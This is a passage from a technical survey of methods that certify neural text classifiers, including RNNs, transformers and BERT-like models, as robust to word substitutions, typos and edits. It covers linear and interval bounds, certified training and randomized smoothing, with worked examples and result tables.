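| Image pieces | 8 | 24 | 32 | 35 | 30 |
| Image pieces | 32 | 18 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Pen movements | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 9 |
| Pen movements | 45 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 6 |

Splitting recovers fewer inputs as sequences get longer. Lin and Hong explain that a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the error accumulated over the sequence. With 128 tanh units and 40 pen movements, splitting recovered none of the 50 inputs. The results for LSTMs were similar. With 8 LSTM units, splitting recovered 38 of 49 inputs when the network read a digit in two pieces, but only 15 of 50 when it read the digit in seven. The largest LSTM had 32 units.

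These counts overstate the practical gain. An input counts as recovered if splitting certifies it at the first radius where the original bounds fail, which is usually only 0.001 above a radius they had already certified. A recovery therefore means that the certified radius grew, but it may have grown very little. Splitting always took longer than computing the bounds alone. It took longer for tanh than for ReLU because the program has to fit new lines around tanh in every case.

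*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* by Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2021) presents PROVER, an earlier method of this kind. Lin and Hong describe it as a gradient-guided method that encloses the network's states in polyhedra, regions with flat sides. They class it among methods that refine the bounds without giving priority to the positions where an error would spread furthest. They do not compare their results with PROVER's or RNN-Guard's, so it is unclear which of the three methods would certify the most on the same networks.

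### Linear bounds for transformers

In a transformer, the verifier also has to bound products of two changing numbers, such as an entry of a query and an entry of a key. POPQORN met this problem in the gates of LSTMs and searched for suitable planes by gradient descent, which would be slow for a transformer because attention contains so many products. Shi and colleagues replaced the search with a formula. If $x$ lies in $[l_x,u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y,u_y]$, then $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$ and $(x-l_x)(u_y-y)$ cannot be negative. Expanding them gives

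$$l_y x+l_x y-l_x l_y\ \leq\ xy\ \leq\ u_y x+l_x y-l_x u_y.$$

The upper and lower bounds on the product $xy$ are both planes, and the largest error of each is the width of $x$'s range times the width of $y$'s. The planes are exact if only one factor can change. Doubling both widths quadruples the largest error. The verifier bounds softmax similarly, using lines for the exponential and the reciprocal and planes for the products.

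The final bound has the same form as POPQORN's, with one term for each position that may change. It takes a lot of computation because every position in one layer depends on every position in the layer before. Shi and colleagues reduced the computation by carrying bounds forward through attention and backward through the other layers. In a test on small models with one changed word, their method took about 25 seconds, while a fully backward method took more than 140 and gave nearly the same radii. The speedup depends on the attacker changing few positions, because the forward part stores coefficients for every position that may change.

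The main experiments used models with up to 3 layers, 4 attention heads and vectors of 256 numbers. The table gives average certified radii, measured as straight-line distance. The last column gives the average distance to the nearest single-word replacement that flips the prediction, found by trying every word in the vocabulary.

| Reviews | Layers | Intervals, one position | Linear bounds, one position | Linear bounds, two positions | Nearest flipping word |
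|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 0.290 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 0.078 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 1.090 |
| Film | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.229 | 0.658 |
| Film | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.149 | 0.628 |
| Film | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.083 | 0.590 |

The effect of depth is much clearer than that of a second position, for which the comparison is only rough. On Yelp, as the model grows from one layer to three, the certified radius for one position falls from 48% to 7% of the distance to the nearest word that flips the prediction, while that distance hardly changes. Much of the fall is therefore probably due to looser bounds. Some of it may not be, because a shift can also move the embedding to points that are not words, and one of these may flip the prediction at a smaller distance. The interval radii are useless even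 for one layer.

Shi and colleagues did not compute the last column for two positions because trying every pair of words would take too long. They also removed the division by the variance from layer normalization to make the models easier to verify. They left out BERT because existing methods could not compute tight bounds for it.

In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) developed DeepT, which uses zonotopes instead of backward linear bounds. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, identify DeepT's main novelty as a "multi-norm" zonotope. An ordinary zonotope limits each unknown separately, which suits an attacker who can move every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$. A multi-norm zonotope can also limit a group of unknowns together, which is needed when the attacker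 is limited by straight-line distance. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, describe two more of DeepT's techniques. One reduces the number of unknowns, which would otherwise keep growing, and the other uses the fact that softmax weights sum to 1.

### Choosing better planes for attention

Shi and colleagues' upper plane is not the only valid one. Starting from $(u_x-x)(y-l_y)\geq 0$ gives a second plane,

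$$xy\ \leq\ l_y x+u_x y-u_x l_y.$$

If both factors lie between −1 and 1, the first plane is $x-y+1$ and the second is $-x+y+1$. At $x=1$ and $y=-1$, where the product is −1, the first plane gives 3 and the second gives −1. These two values swap at $x=-1$ and $y=1$. Taking the lower plane at each point gives a better bound than either plane alone, but this bound has a crease where the planes cross. If a verifier kept both planes for every product, the number of combinations it had to handle would grow exponentially with the number of products.

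Liu and colleagues get around this with ReLU. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the two planes, the lower of them is

$$\min(U_1,U_2)=U_1-\text{ReLU}(U_1-U_2).$$

Earlier verifiers had good linear bounds for ReLU, such as $\text{ReLU}(z) \ge \alpha z$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Substituting this bound gives the upper bound $(1-\alpha)U_1+\alpha U_2$, a single plane that blends the original two. Setting $\alpha=0$ recovers Shi and colleagues' plane. Lower bounds work the same way.

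The method, BuFFeT, has two versions. The quick one, r-BuFFeT, sets $\alpha$ to 1 if the range of $U_1-U_2$ extends further above zero than below, and to 0 if it extends further below. The slow one, o-BuFFeT, uses the gradient of the final margin bound to improve all the $\alpha$ values together, and can stop as soon as the bound is positive. The proof is valid for any $\alpha$ values between 0 and 1, so a poor choice only makes the bound less precise.

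The quick version's rule, as printed, always produces a tie between the planes $U_1$ and $U_2$. At one corner of the rectangle of allowed values, $U_1$ is exact and $U_2$ is too high by the product of the two widths, and the reverse holds at the opposite corner. The planes agree at the other two corners, so the range of $U_1-U_2$ is always symmetric about zero. The gains that Liu and colleagues report for r-BuFFeT presumably come from how their program computes this range or breaks ties.

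They tested both versions on ten models, with 140 verification tasks for each. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, 8 attention heads and vectors of 512 numbers. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. With one layer, BuFFeT certified about the same radii as Shi and colleagues' method. With six layers, its radii were at most 1.8 times as large for r-BuFFeT and 3.6 times for o-BuFFeT. For TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. The quick version sometimes did worse than Shi and colleagues' method on the deeper models, and the slow one did worse on a single task.

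The table gives the average time in seconds to find the largest certified radius for a sentence from a film review.

| Model | Shi and colleagues | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

The slow version takes 33 to 97 times as long as Shi and colleagues' method because each round of improvement repeats the whole calculation. The extra time can change the result. In one Yelp task, the fixed planes gave a negative margin bound, while o-BuFFeT reached a positive one after about 800 rounds.

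BuFFeT's formulas allow any set of words to change, but Liu and colleagues tested it with only one changed word at a time. Its planes might help more when several words change, because both factors of a product would then tend to have wider ranges.

### Sizes that exact methods can handle

An exact verifier removes looseness but can handle only much smaller problems. Liao and colleagues verified a one-layer transformer for lane-departure warning whose input was ten time steps of 14 measurements each. They replaced softmax with sparsemax, a similar but piecewise-linear function, so that an optimisation program could represent the network exactly. The networks had about 1,600 neurons.

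Liao and colleagues let the attacker change only the last time step. Solving the resulting problem exactly involved about 2,500 yes-or-no variables and 700 quadratic constraints. Two shortcuts cut the average time on five test inputs from 39 minutes to under 4, but in a larger comparison some inputs still took more than an hour, even though only one position could change.

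## Training classifiers against word substitutions at every position

Interval bounds take little computation, but they are too loose to certify most ordinary networks. In September 2019, two research groups kept the verifier and trained text classifiers whose interval bounds are tight. Jia and colleagues trained classifiers against word swaps at every position. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, trained small convolutional networks against a limited number of synonyms or typing errors. Both groups first had to turn a list of words into a region that a verifier can pass through a network.

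### Enclosing a word and its substitutes

Jia and colleagues use the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the allowed words. If $S$ is the set containing the original word and its substitutes, and $\phi(w)_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the embedding of word $w$, the box runs in that coordinate from

$$\ell_j=\min_{w\in S}\phi(w)_j\qquad\text{to}\qquad u_j=\max_{w\in S}\phi(w)_j.$$

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, $x$ and $y$. The original word is at (1, 1) and its three substitutes are at (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 4). The box runs from 1 to 4 in both directions, so its area is 9. The convex hull of the four points, the smallest region without dents that contains them, is a parallelogram with an area of 3. Two thirds of the box therefore lies outside the hull, and the box corners at (1, 4) and (4, 1) are not close to any of the words.

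This empty space can prevent the verifier from certifying a robust input. Let the margin be $M=2+x-y$. It equals 2 for the original word and 1, 3 and 2 for the substitutes, so no swap flips the prediction. Over the hull, the lowest margin is also 1, because a linear function reaches its minimum over a hull at one of the corners. Over the box, the lowest margin is −1, at (1, 4), so the verifier rejects the input.

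Jia and colleagues reduce the empty space by training an extra layer that transforms each embedding before the verifier draws the box. In the example, a layer that outputs $x-y$ and $x+y$ moves the four words to (0, 2), (−1, 5), (1, 5) and (0, 8). The new box limits $x-y$ to between −1 and 1, so the bound on the margin rises to 1, which is exact. The real layer also applies ReLU. Without this layer, or with the boxes drawn before it, their convolutional network never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the reviews used for tuning.

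The verifier builds one box for each position and passes all the boxes through the network together. Every combination of allowed words lies inside these boxes, so one pass covers them all. For the film reviews in this study, the median number of combinations per review was $10^{31}$ and the largest was $10^{271}$. LSTMs and attention needed new interval rules. For instance, the minimum and maximum of the product of two ranges are among the four products of their endpoints, and a softmax weight is largest when its own score is at its highest and all the other scores are at their lowest.

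### A stretched hull for a limited budget

Huang and colleagues consider boxes too loose for an attacker who can make only a few swaps, because the boxes also contain texts with every word swapped. They join the embeddings of a sentence into one long vector. Let $X_0$ be the vector for the clean sentence, and let $P_1,\dots,P_M$ be the vectors for all the sentences that differ from it by one swap. The convex hull of these $M+1$ points covers an attacker who can make one swap. To cover up to $k$ swaps, the verifier scales the hull by a factor of $k$, keeping $X_0$ fixed.

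To see why the stretched hull is large enough, suppose the attacker makes $k$ swaps, and number the sentences so that $P_1,\dots,P_k$ each contain one of them. The swaps change separate parts of the long vector, so the attacker's sentence is

$$X_0+\sum_{i=1}^{k}(P_i-X_0)\ =\ \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl[X_0+k\,(P_i-X_0)\bigr].$$

Each term in square brackets is a corner of the stretched hull, so their average lies inside the hull. If the attacker makes fewer than $k$ swaps, the clean sentence, which is also a corner, takes the remaining weight in the average. The verifier passes the $M+1$ corners through the first layer to get exact bounds for the hull at that layer. It uses ordinary intervals for the later layers.

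Whether the hull or the boxes are tighter depends on the budget. For example, if a unit adds up the embeddings in the toy review "one of the best films ever made", the three swaps might lower the sum by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With a budget of two swaps, the largest true drop is 0.7, while the stretched hull gives a bound of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the boxes give 1.0. With a budget of three, the boxes give the exact drop of 1.0, while the hull gives 1.2.

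### Putting the bound into training

Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. From the final intervals, the verifier can also compute an upper bound on the loss over all allowed inputs. Jia and colleagues minimise a mixture of the two,

$$(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\kappa\,L_{\text{upper}},$$

where $\kappa$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues use the same kind of mixture. The training algorithm can reduce the second term by making the network more robust or by making its intervals tighter, and a certificate needs both.

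Large boxes at the start make training harder, so Jia and colleagues begin with boxes shrunk to single points and grow them to full size. Starting with full-size boxes lowered their convolutional network's certified accuracy by five percentage points. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

They also considered a much simpler defence, which gives all neighbouring words the same embedding so that swaps have no effect. But neighbours have neighbours of their own, so 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary would share one embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

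### What certified training achieved in 2019

Jia and colleagues tested models on classifying film reviews and on inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For inference, the attacker could change only the second sentence. Jia and colleagues compared certified training with normal training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly altered copies of each training text. Each cell below gives accuracy under the genetic attack, then certified accuracy, both in per cent.

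| Task | Network | Normal | Augmentation | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Average of word vectors | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| Film reviews | Convolutional | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| Film reviews | LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| Inference | Sum of word vectors | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| Inference | Attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

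With certified training, the two figures differ by at most 2.3 points. The LSTM did worst on film reviews, and Jia and colleagues suggest that its long chain of computations makes the bounds looser.

Robust training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on film reviews, and from 83% to 79% for the word-sum model on inference. The robust convolutional network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, whereas attacking them took more than three hours.

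Huang and colleagues used smaller budgets, so they could usually check every altered sentence and measure true robust accuracy directly. They took synonyms from a database of paraphrases and kept those with a matching part of speech. A typing error replaced a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. With up to three changes allowed, a sentence had at most 5,136 variants for synonyms and 1.4 million for typing errors. The table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under HotFlip (an attack that uses gradients to choose its swaps), and true robust accuracy.

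| Training | Film sentences, 3 synonyms | Film sentences, 3 typos | News, 2 typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1 |
| Augmentation | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6 | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7 | 88.4 / 77.5 / 72.0 |
| On HotFlip's examples | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6 |
| Certified | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1 |

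Training on HotFlip's own adversarial examples appears to work best against three typing errors, with 74.9% accuracy under attack. Accuracy falls to 25.8% under the exhaustive check. For example, HotFlip missed the change from "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times", which turns the prediction from negative to positive.

Their bounds were looser than those of Jia and colleagues. The network trained against three synonyms had a certified accuracy of 44.5%, far below its true accuracy of 76.5%. This is partly because synonyms can be far apart in embedding space, which makes the hull large. Embeddings designed to keep synonyms close together raised the share of certified sentences by up to 33.2%.

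### Why augmentation falls short

Augmentation trains a network on typical altered texts, but an attacker looks for the worst one. Suppose a text has 20 words with eight substitutes each, and for every word exactly one substitute lowers the margin, by 0.1. If each position picks one of its nine options at random, an altered copy contains on average about two of these damaging swaps, which lower the margin by 0.22. An attacker can choose all 20 damaging swaps and lower the margin by 2.0. Only about one random copy in 55,000 lowers it by 1.0 or more.

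Jia and colleagues tried up to 64 augmented copies per review and still could not match the robustness of certified training. The genetic attack often succeeded against the augmented network by changing many words, whereas against the certified network it either succeeded after a couple of changes or failed. The certified network's remaining errors were mostly on reviews where its confidence had been low from the start. It had been more than 70% confident in only 14% of them, compared with 87% for the augmented network.

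Augmentation does much better when the attacker has fewer options. In the inference task, where only one sentence can change, its accuracy under attack came within seven points of certified training's. In true robust accuracy, it came within five points when the attacker could use up to three synonyms, but was 59 points behind when the attacker could make up to three typing errors. The number of variants may not explain all of the difference between synonyms and typing errors, because typing errors also produce strings that rarely appear in ordinary training text.

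### Keeping count of edits in an LSTM

The boxes of Jia and colleagues cover swaps at every position at once, so they can't certify a review that is safe against two swaps but not against three. The stretched hull can certify such a review, but Huang and colleagues used it only for convolutional networks. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2021) introduced ARC, a method for LSTMs that limits the number of edits by keeping a separate box of hidden states for each number of edits made so far.

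With word swaps only, let $B_t^{\,j}$ be a box containing every state the network can be in after $t$ words, exactly $j$ of them swapped. There are two ways to reach such a state. Either word $t$ is unchanged and the $j$ swaps came earlier, or word $t$ is a swap and $j-1$ came earlier. ARC computes both boxes and takes the smallest box that contains them, an operation called a join and written $\sqcup$:

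$$B_t^{\,j}\ =\ F\!\left(x^{(t)},\,B_{t-1}^{\,j}\right)\ \sqcup\ F\!\left(\text{box}(S_t),\,B_{t-1}^{\,j-1}\right).$$

Here $F$ is one step of the network computed with intervals, and $S_t$ is the set of substitutes for word $t$. The toy network is simpler than an LSTM, but it shows how the intervals are tracked. On the review "one of the best films ever made", its state stays at 0 for the first three words and then changes as follows.

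| After the word at | No swaps | One swap | Two swaps | Three swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "best" | 0.762 | 0.537 | – | – |
| "films" | 0.745 | 0.579 to 0.627 | 0.411 | – |
| "ever" | 0.632 | 0.522 to 0.556 | 0.389 | – |
| "made" | 0.682 | 0.487 to 0.639 | 0.399 to 0.530 | 0.282 |

The one-swap entry for "films" joins two cases. Swapping only "best" gives 0.627, and swapping only "films" gives 0.579. The classifier predicts "positive" if the final state is above 0.35. The lowest final state with up to two swaps is 0.399, so ARC certifies the review for a budget of two. The method of Jia and colleagues must allow for all three swaps, so it cannot certify the review.

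Joining keeps the number of boxes small but makes them looser. For example, the join of the ranges 1 to 2 and 10 to 12 is 1 to 12, which also includes everything between 2 and 10.

Other edits need small changes to the rule. A deleted word never enters the network, so ARC copies the previous box and adds one to the count. A duplicated word goes through the network twice. Each kind of edit has its own count, so with up to two deletions and two synonyms there are 3 × 3 = 9 boxes at each position, and the work grows in proportion to the length of the text. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni note that a 2020 method by Kaidi Xu and others had already done this for substitutions alone.

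The LSTMs had 100 hidden units and were trained on sentences from film reviews. In the results below, an attack can duplicate up to two words and replace up to two with synonyms. One such attack changes a correct negative prediction to positive by turning "this is pretty dicey material" into "this becomes pretty pretty dicey material" and doubling the full stop.

| Training | Clean | Under HotFlip | True robust | Certified |
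|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.6% | 64.0% | 55.1% | 0.5% |
| Augmentation | 84.7% | 70.2% | 61.5% | 0.3% |
| On HotFlip's examples | 82.5% | 75.9% | 62.0% | 0.0% |
| ARC | 80.2% | 70.0% | 64.0% | 55.4% |

ARC's advantage in true robustness is modest, at two to nine points. Its main benefit is that most of the network's robustness can be proved, though the provable share shrinks as more edits are allowed. With up to one edit of each kind, 63.7% of sentences were certified and 67.3% were truly robust. With up to three of each, 49.5% were certified and 61.9% were truly robust, so most of the drop in certified sentences came from looser bounds. With up to five of each, when one sentence could have about $10^{10}$ variants, ARC still certified 41.7%.

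Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni also compared training methods for LSTMs on full-length film reviews, allowing up to two synonyms. ASCC, a 2021 method, encloses each word's substitutes in a convex hull and trains on the worst point it can find. This can underestimate the worst case, so ASCC gives no certificate.

| Training | Clean | True robust | Certified by ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, every position | 76.8% | 68.3% | 64.8% |
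| ASCC, every position | 82.8% | 80.8% | 0.0% |
| ARC, up to two swaps | 86.3% | 78.2% | 71.0% |

The comparison favours ARC because it trained its network for exactly the budget used in the test, whereas the other two methods trained for swaps at every position. Even so, ASCC's network was the most robust of the three. Zero certified accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of robustness for a network that was not trained to produce tight intervals.

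A comparison with POPQORN supports the same conclusion. On 100 sentences with up to three synonyms, ARC certified 67% for a network trained with ARC, and POPQORN certified 22%. For a normally trained network, ARC certified 5% and POPQORN 28%. POPQORN was at a disadvantage because it had to cover a ball of embeddings large enough to include the most distant synonym. It also crashed on 45% of the sentences for the ARC-trained network. POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence, compared with 0.17 seconds for ARC.

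### Was RNN-Guard first?

In 2019, Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM against word substitutions at every position and certified 63.0% of their test reviews. ARC followed in 2021, and the survey by Goyal and colleagues listed it in 2022 among certificates for recurrent networks, next to POPQORN. In *RNN-Guard*, published in 2023, Zhang and colleagues claim the "first certified defense against multi-frame attacks" for recurrent networks, where a frame is a position, and the first certified training method against such attacks. Both claims are wrong for word substitutions, since the work by Jia and colleagues came more than three years earlier. POPQORN's all-position bounds also contradict the claim to the first certified defense, for embedding shifts.

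Zhang and colleagues define their threat model as embedding shifts and may have meant only those, but they motivate their work with DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack, which change characters and words. Their review of certified defences for recurrent networks names only POPQORN and Cert-RNN, and they describe extending such methods to words as an open problem. Interval methods had solved this in 2019 by putting a box around a word's substitutes. RNN-Guard's verifier could start from the same boxes, because a box is a simple kind of zonotope.

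The two threat models also overlap. A proof by Jia and colleagues covers every point in the boxes, including points that are not words, so it also shows that certain shifts of the word vectors at every position cannot change the prediction. It does not guarantee robustness within a fixed radius $\varepsilon$ around each word, because the size of a box depends on the word's substitutes, and the box for a word with no substitutes is a single point.

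### Work since 2021

Interval training has not worked well on large networks. Huang and colleagues warned in 2019 that their bounds would probably loosen as networks got deeper. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) confirms this for BERT, where interval training produced no usable certificate, which the paper attributes to bounds that grow exponentially with depth. The paper reports certified accuracies of 76.45% on film reviews and 90.58% on Yelp reviews for its own method.

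Bouri and Saoud (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) also address substitutions at every position, but they use growth bounds, which limit how much a change in each input can change the output. Both papers keep essentially the 2019 goal that the prediction should hold for every combination of nearby words. They define the allowed swaps only by a number of neighbours and a distance limit, without the language-model filter that Jia and colleagues applied at test time, so certified accuracies under the two definitions are not directly comparable.

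For large language models, *CluCERT* (2025) again covers only attacks that change a limited number of words. It classifies many versions of a text, each keeping only a random selection of the words, and many of these versions contain none of the attacker's changes. It does not pass a region of possible inputs through the network, so the network's depth does not loosen the bound.

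## Certificates for a fixed number of changed tokens by random sampling

CluCERT uses randomized smoothing, which treats the network as a black box. The defender makes many randomly damaged copies of a text by masking, deleting or replacing some of its words, runs the network on every copy and returns the most common prediction. The certificate applies to this procedure, called the smoothed classifier, not to the network itself. If an attacker changes a few words, the predictions can change only on copies where those words are still visible.

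### How many votes an attacker can change

Suppose a text has $T$ positions. Each copy shows $s$ of them, chosen at random, and has a mask symbol everywhere else. If the attacker changes $k$ positions, the chance that a copy shows none of them is

$$q_k=\binom{T-k}{s}\Big/\binom{T}{s},$$

because all $s$ visible positions must come from the $T-k$ that the attacker left alone.

Now mask the clean text and the altered text at the same positions. If the mask covers every change, the two copies are identical and get the same vote. Votes can differ only for the remaining share of copies, $1-q_k$. In the worst case, all of those copies voted correctly on the clean text and vote wrongly on the altered one. If a share $p$ of the clean copies votes for the correct class, at least $p-(1-q_k)$ of the altered copies still do. With two classes, the prediction is therefore safe if

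$$p-(1-q_k)>\tfrac12.$$

For $T=20$ and $s=5$, a single changed position stays hidden in 75% of copies, so the correct class needs more than 0.75 of the clean vote. Two changed positions both stay hidden in 55.3% of copies, which raises the required share to 0.947. Three changed positions all stay hidden in 39.9% of copies, and the required share is 1.10, so even a unanimous vote can't certify the text against three changes.

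Since $q_k$ depends only on how many positions change, one calculation covers every choice of positions and every replacement word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a budget of two covers about 475 billion altered versions of the 20-word text. The proof also holds however the changes interact, because it assumes that every copy showing a changed word votes wrongly.

### Showing fewer words

Showing the classifier fewer words is more likely to leave out the attacker's changes. The table gives the share of the vote that the correct class must exceed in a 20-word text.

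| Words shown | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Largest possible budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | impossible | 2 |
| 10 | impossible | impossible | impossible | 0 |

The drawback is that the classifier gets less information. A copy of "one of the best films ever made" that shows only "of" and "ever" reveals nothing about the film.

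For some texts, no choice of $s$ gives a certificate. Suppose a single word decides the class, and the classifier is right whenever it sees that word and guesses otherwise. Its vote share is then $\tfrac12+\tfrac{s}{2T}$, but a certificate for one change requires more than $\tfrac12+\tfrac{s}{T}$. The certificate should fail here, because changing the decisive word can change the correct answer.

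Randomly masking a share $\beta$ of the words in a long text hides all $k$ changes in about $\beta^k$ of the masked copies. A majority vote can certify $k$ changes only if $\beta^k$ is above one half, so $k$ can be at most 3 when $\beta$ is 80%, 6 at 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%.

### Estimating the vote

The proof uses $p$, the vote share over all possible masks. The 20-word text has 15,504 masks, which a program could check, but a 228-word email with 23 words left visible has about $10^{31}$. The defender therefore samples masks at random and replaces $p$ with a lower confidence bound, a value that the true share exceeds with a stated probability.

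Suppose the classifier labels 950 of 1,000 sampled copies of the 20-word text correctly. The observed share of 0.950 is just above the 0.947 needed to certify two changes, but its 95% lower bound is about 0.937, so the defender can certify only one change. If the classifier labels 95,000 of 100,000 copies correctly, the bound rises to about 0.949 and the defender can certify two.

A guarantee from random sampling is weaker than one from interval bounds because it holds only at a chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence, the sampling procedure has up to a 5% chance of overestimating the vote share, in which case the certificate may be false. More samples tighten the bound on the vote share but don't change the 5% limit, which depends on the confidence level.

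### Five ways to damage a text

The kind of random damage determines which changes a method can certify. The best-known methods date from 2020 to 2024.

| Method | Random damage | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER (2020) | Replaces words with synonyms | Swaps within synonym lists |
| RanMASK (2021) | Masks a fixed share of words | Replacement by any word |
| RS-Del (2023) | Deletes items from a sequence | Insertion, deletion or replacement of any item |
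| Text-CRS (2023) | Shuffles positions and blanks or adds noise to embeddings | Limited movement of words and limited changes to their vectors |
| CERT-ED (2024) | Deletes words | Insertion, deletion or replacement of any word |

SAFER builds each damaged copy by picking every word at random from the original word and its synonyms. Chen and colleagues point out that this leads to the same kind of bound as masking, because a damaged copy is either equally likely to come from the clean and the altered text or can come from only one of them. For instance, if a word and its substitute each have ten options and share eight, swapping them leaves 80% of the copies unaffected. Two such swaps leave 64% unaffected, so the correct class needs more than 0.86 of the vote. The method can preserve most of a sentence's meaning, but its certificate doesn't cover words outside the synonym lists.

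RanMASK covers any replacement word, but a single inserted word voids its certificate. The insertion adds a position, so a masked copy of the altered text never matches a masked copy of the original. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) solves this by deleting words instead of masking them. It extends RS-Del, which handled only two classes and had been applied to detecting malware.

If the defender deletes each word with probability $\beta$, there are three bounds on the correct share of the vote after an attack, one for each kind of edit:

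- Replacing $k$ words leaves at least $p-(1-\beta^k)$, as with masking.
- Inserting $k$ words leaves at least $\beta^k p$. With probability $\beta^k$, the random deletions remove everything the attacker added, and what remains is an ordinary copy of the clean text.
- Deleting $k$ words leaves at least $1-(1-p)/\beta^k$. A share $\beta^k$ of the clean copies had already lost those words, and at worst all the wrong votes came from these copies.

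With two classes, $\beta=0.9$ and $p=0.9$, the text is safe against 4 replacements, 5 insertions or 15 deletions. Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove that replacements are the worst case for a mixed attack, so the text is also safe against any mix of 4 edits. Their table of formulas appears to swap insertion and deletion, because it describes the edits that turn the attacked text into the certified text rather than the reverse.

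Text-CRS also addresses insertions and deletions, but Huang, Marchant and colleagues argue that its certificate is empty for texts of more than two words. Text-CRS represents a deletion by turning the word into padding and moving it to the end. In a window of $n$ positions, deleting the first word moves one item by $n-1$ places and $n-1$ items by one place, a total of $2(n-1)$. The method can certify a total movement of at most $n$, which is less than $2(n-1)$ when $n > 2$. This argument assumes that the text fills the window. If only $m$ positions hold words, the new padding only has to move to the end of those words, for a total of $2(m-1)$. So a text that fills less than about half the window could still get a certificate against one deletion if the vote were nearly unanimous.

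### How many changes RanMASK and CERT-ED certify

Huang, Marchant and colleagues compared the two methods on RoBERTa, a transformer related to BERT, after training it on damaged texts. They used 1,000 copies of each text to predict its class and 4,000 to estimate its certified radius (here, the largest certified budget) at 95% confidence. Each cell below gives clean accuracy in per cent, then the median certified radius. The percentages in the headings are the shares of words masked or deleted.

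| Texts (average words) | RanMASK 80% | RanMASK 90% | RanMASK 95% | CERT-ED 80% | CERT-ED 90% | CERT-ED 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (38) | 93.9 / 2 | 92.4 / 4 | 88.9 / 4 | 93.3 / 2 | 91.7 / 3 | 87.8 / 3 |
| Film reviews (231) | 90.2 / 1 | 86.9 / 2 | 50.0 / 2 | 89.6 / 1 | 88.3 / 2 | 85.6 / 3 |
| Spam (228) | 97.9 / 3 | 97.7 / 6 | 96.1 / 11 | 97.8 / 3 | 97.8 / 6 | 97.8 / 10 |
| Unreliable news (270) | 98.7 / 3 | 97.9 / 6 | 95.6 / 10 | 98.9 / 3 | 98.3 / 6 | 96.1 / 10 |
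| Satirical news (385) | 93.1 / 2 | 92.1 / 4 | 90.1 / 7 | 95.6 / 2 | 93.2 / 5 | 92.1 / 8 |

A median radius of 6 means that certified accuracy is at least 50% for a budget of six and no more than 50% for seven, provided that the median counts misclassified texts as having radius 0. RanMASK's odd result on film reviews suggests that it does. Its accuracy there is 50.0%, which is what a network would score if it gave every review the same label. No attack can fool such a network, so its correct predictions should have large radii. The median radius of 2 makes sense if the misclassified half counts as 0 and the smallest radius in the other half is 4, from a four-word review, because the median is then the average of 0 and 4. The reported size of the certified set fits this explanation exactly.

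The median radii for spam and unreliable news reach the limits that a majority vote allows, which are 3 at 80% and 6 at 90%, so they are limited by the formula rather than the classifier. The network can evidently recognise spam from a tenth of its words. Film reviews are harder, and Huang, Marchant and colleagues suggest that this is because their sentiment can depend on a single word, such as "not".

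Deleting 99% of the words raises CERT-ED's median radius for spam to 25, but clean accuracy falls to 84.2%. On news topics, accuracy falls to 25.1%, which is no better than guessing among four classes. At this deletion rate, about two thirds of the copies of a 38-word item contain no words.

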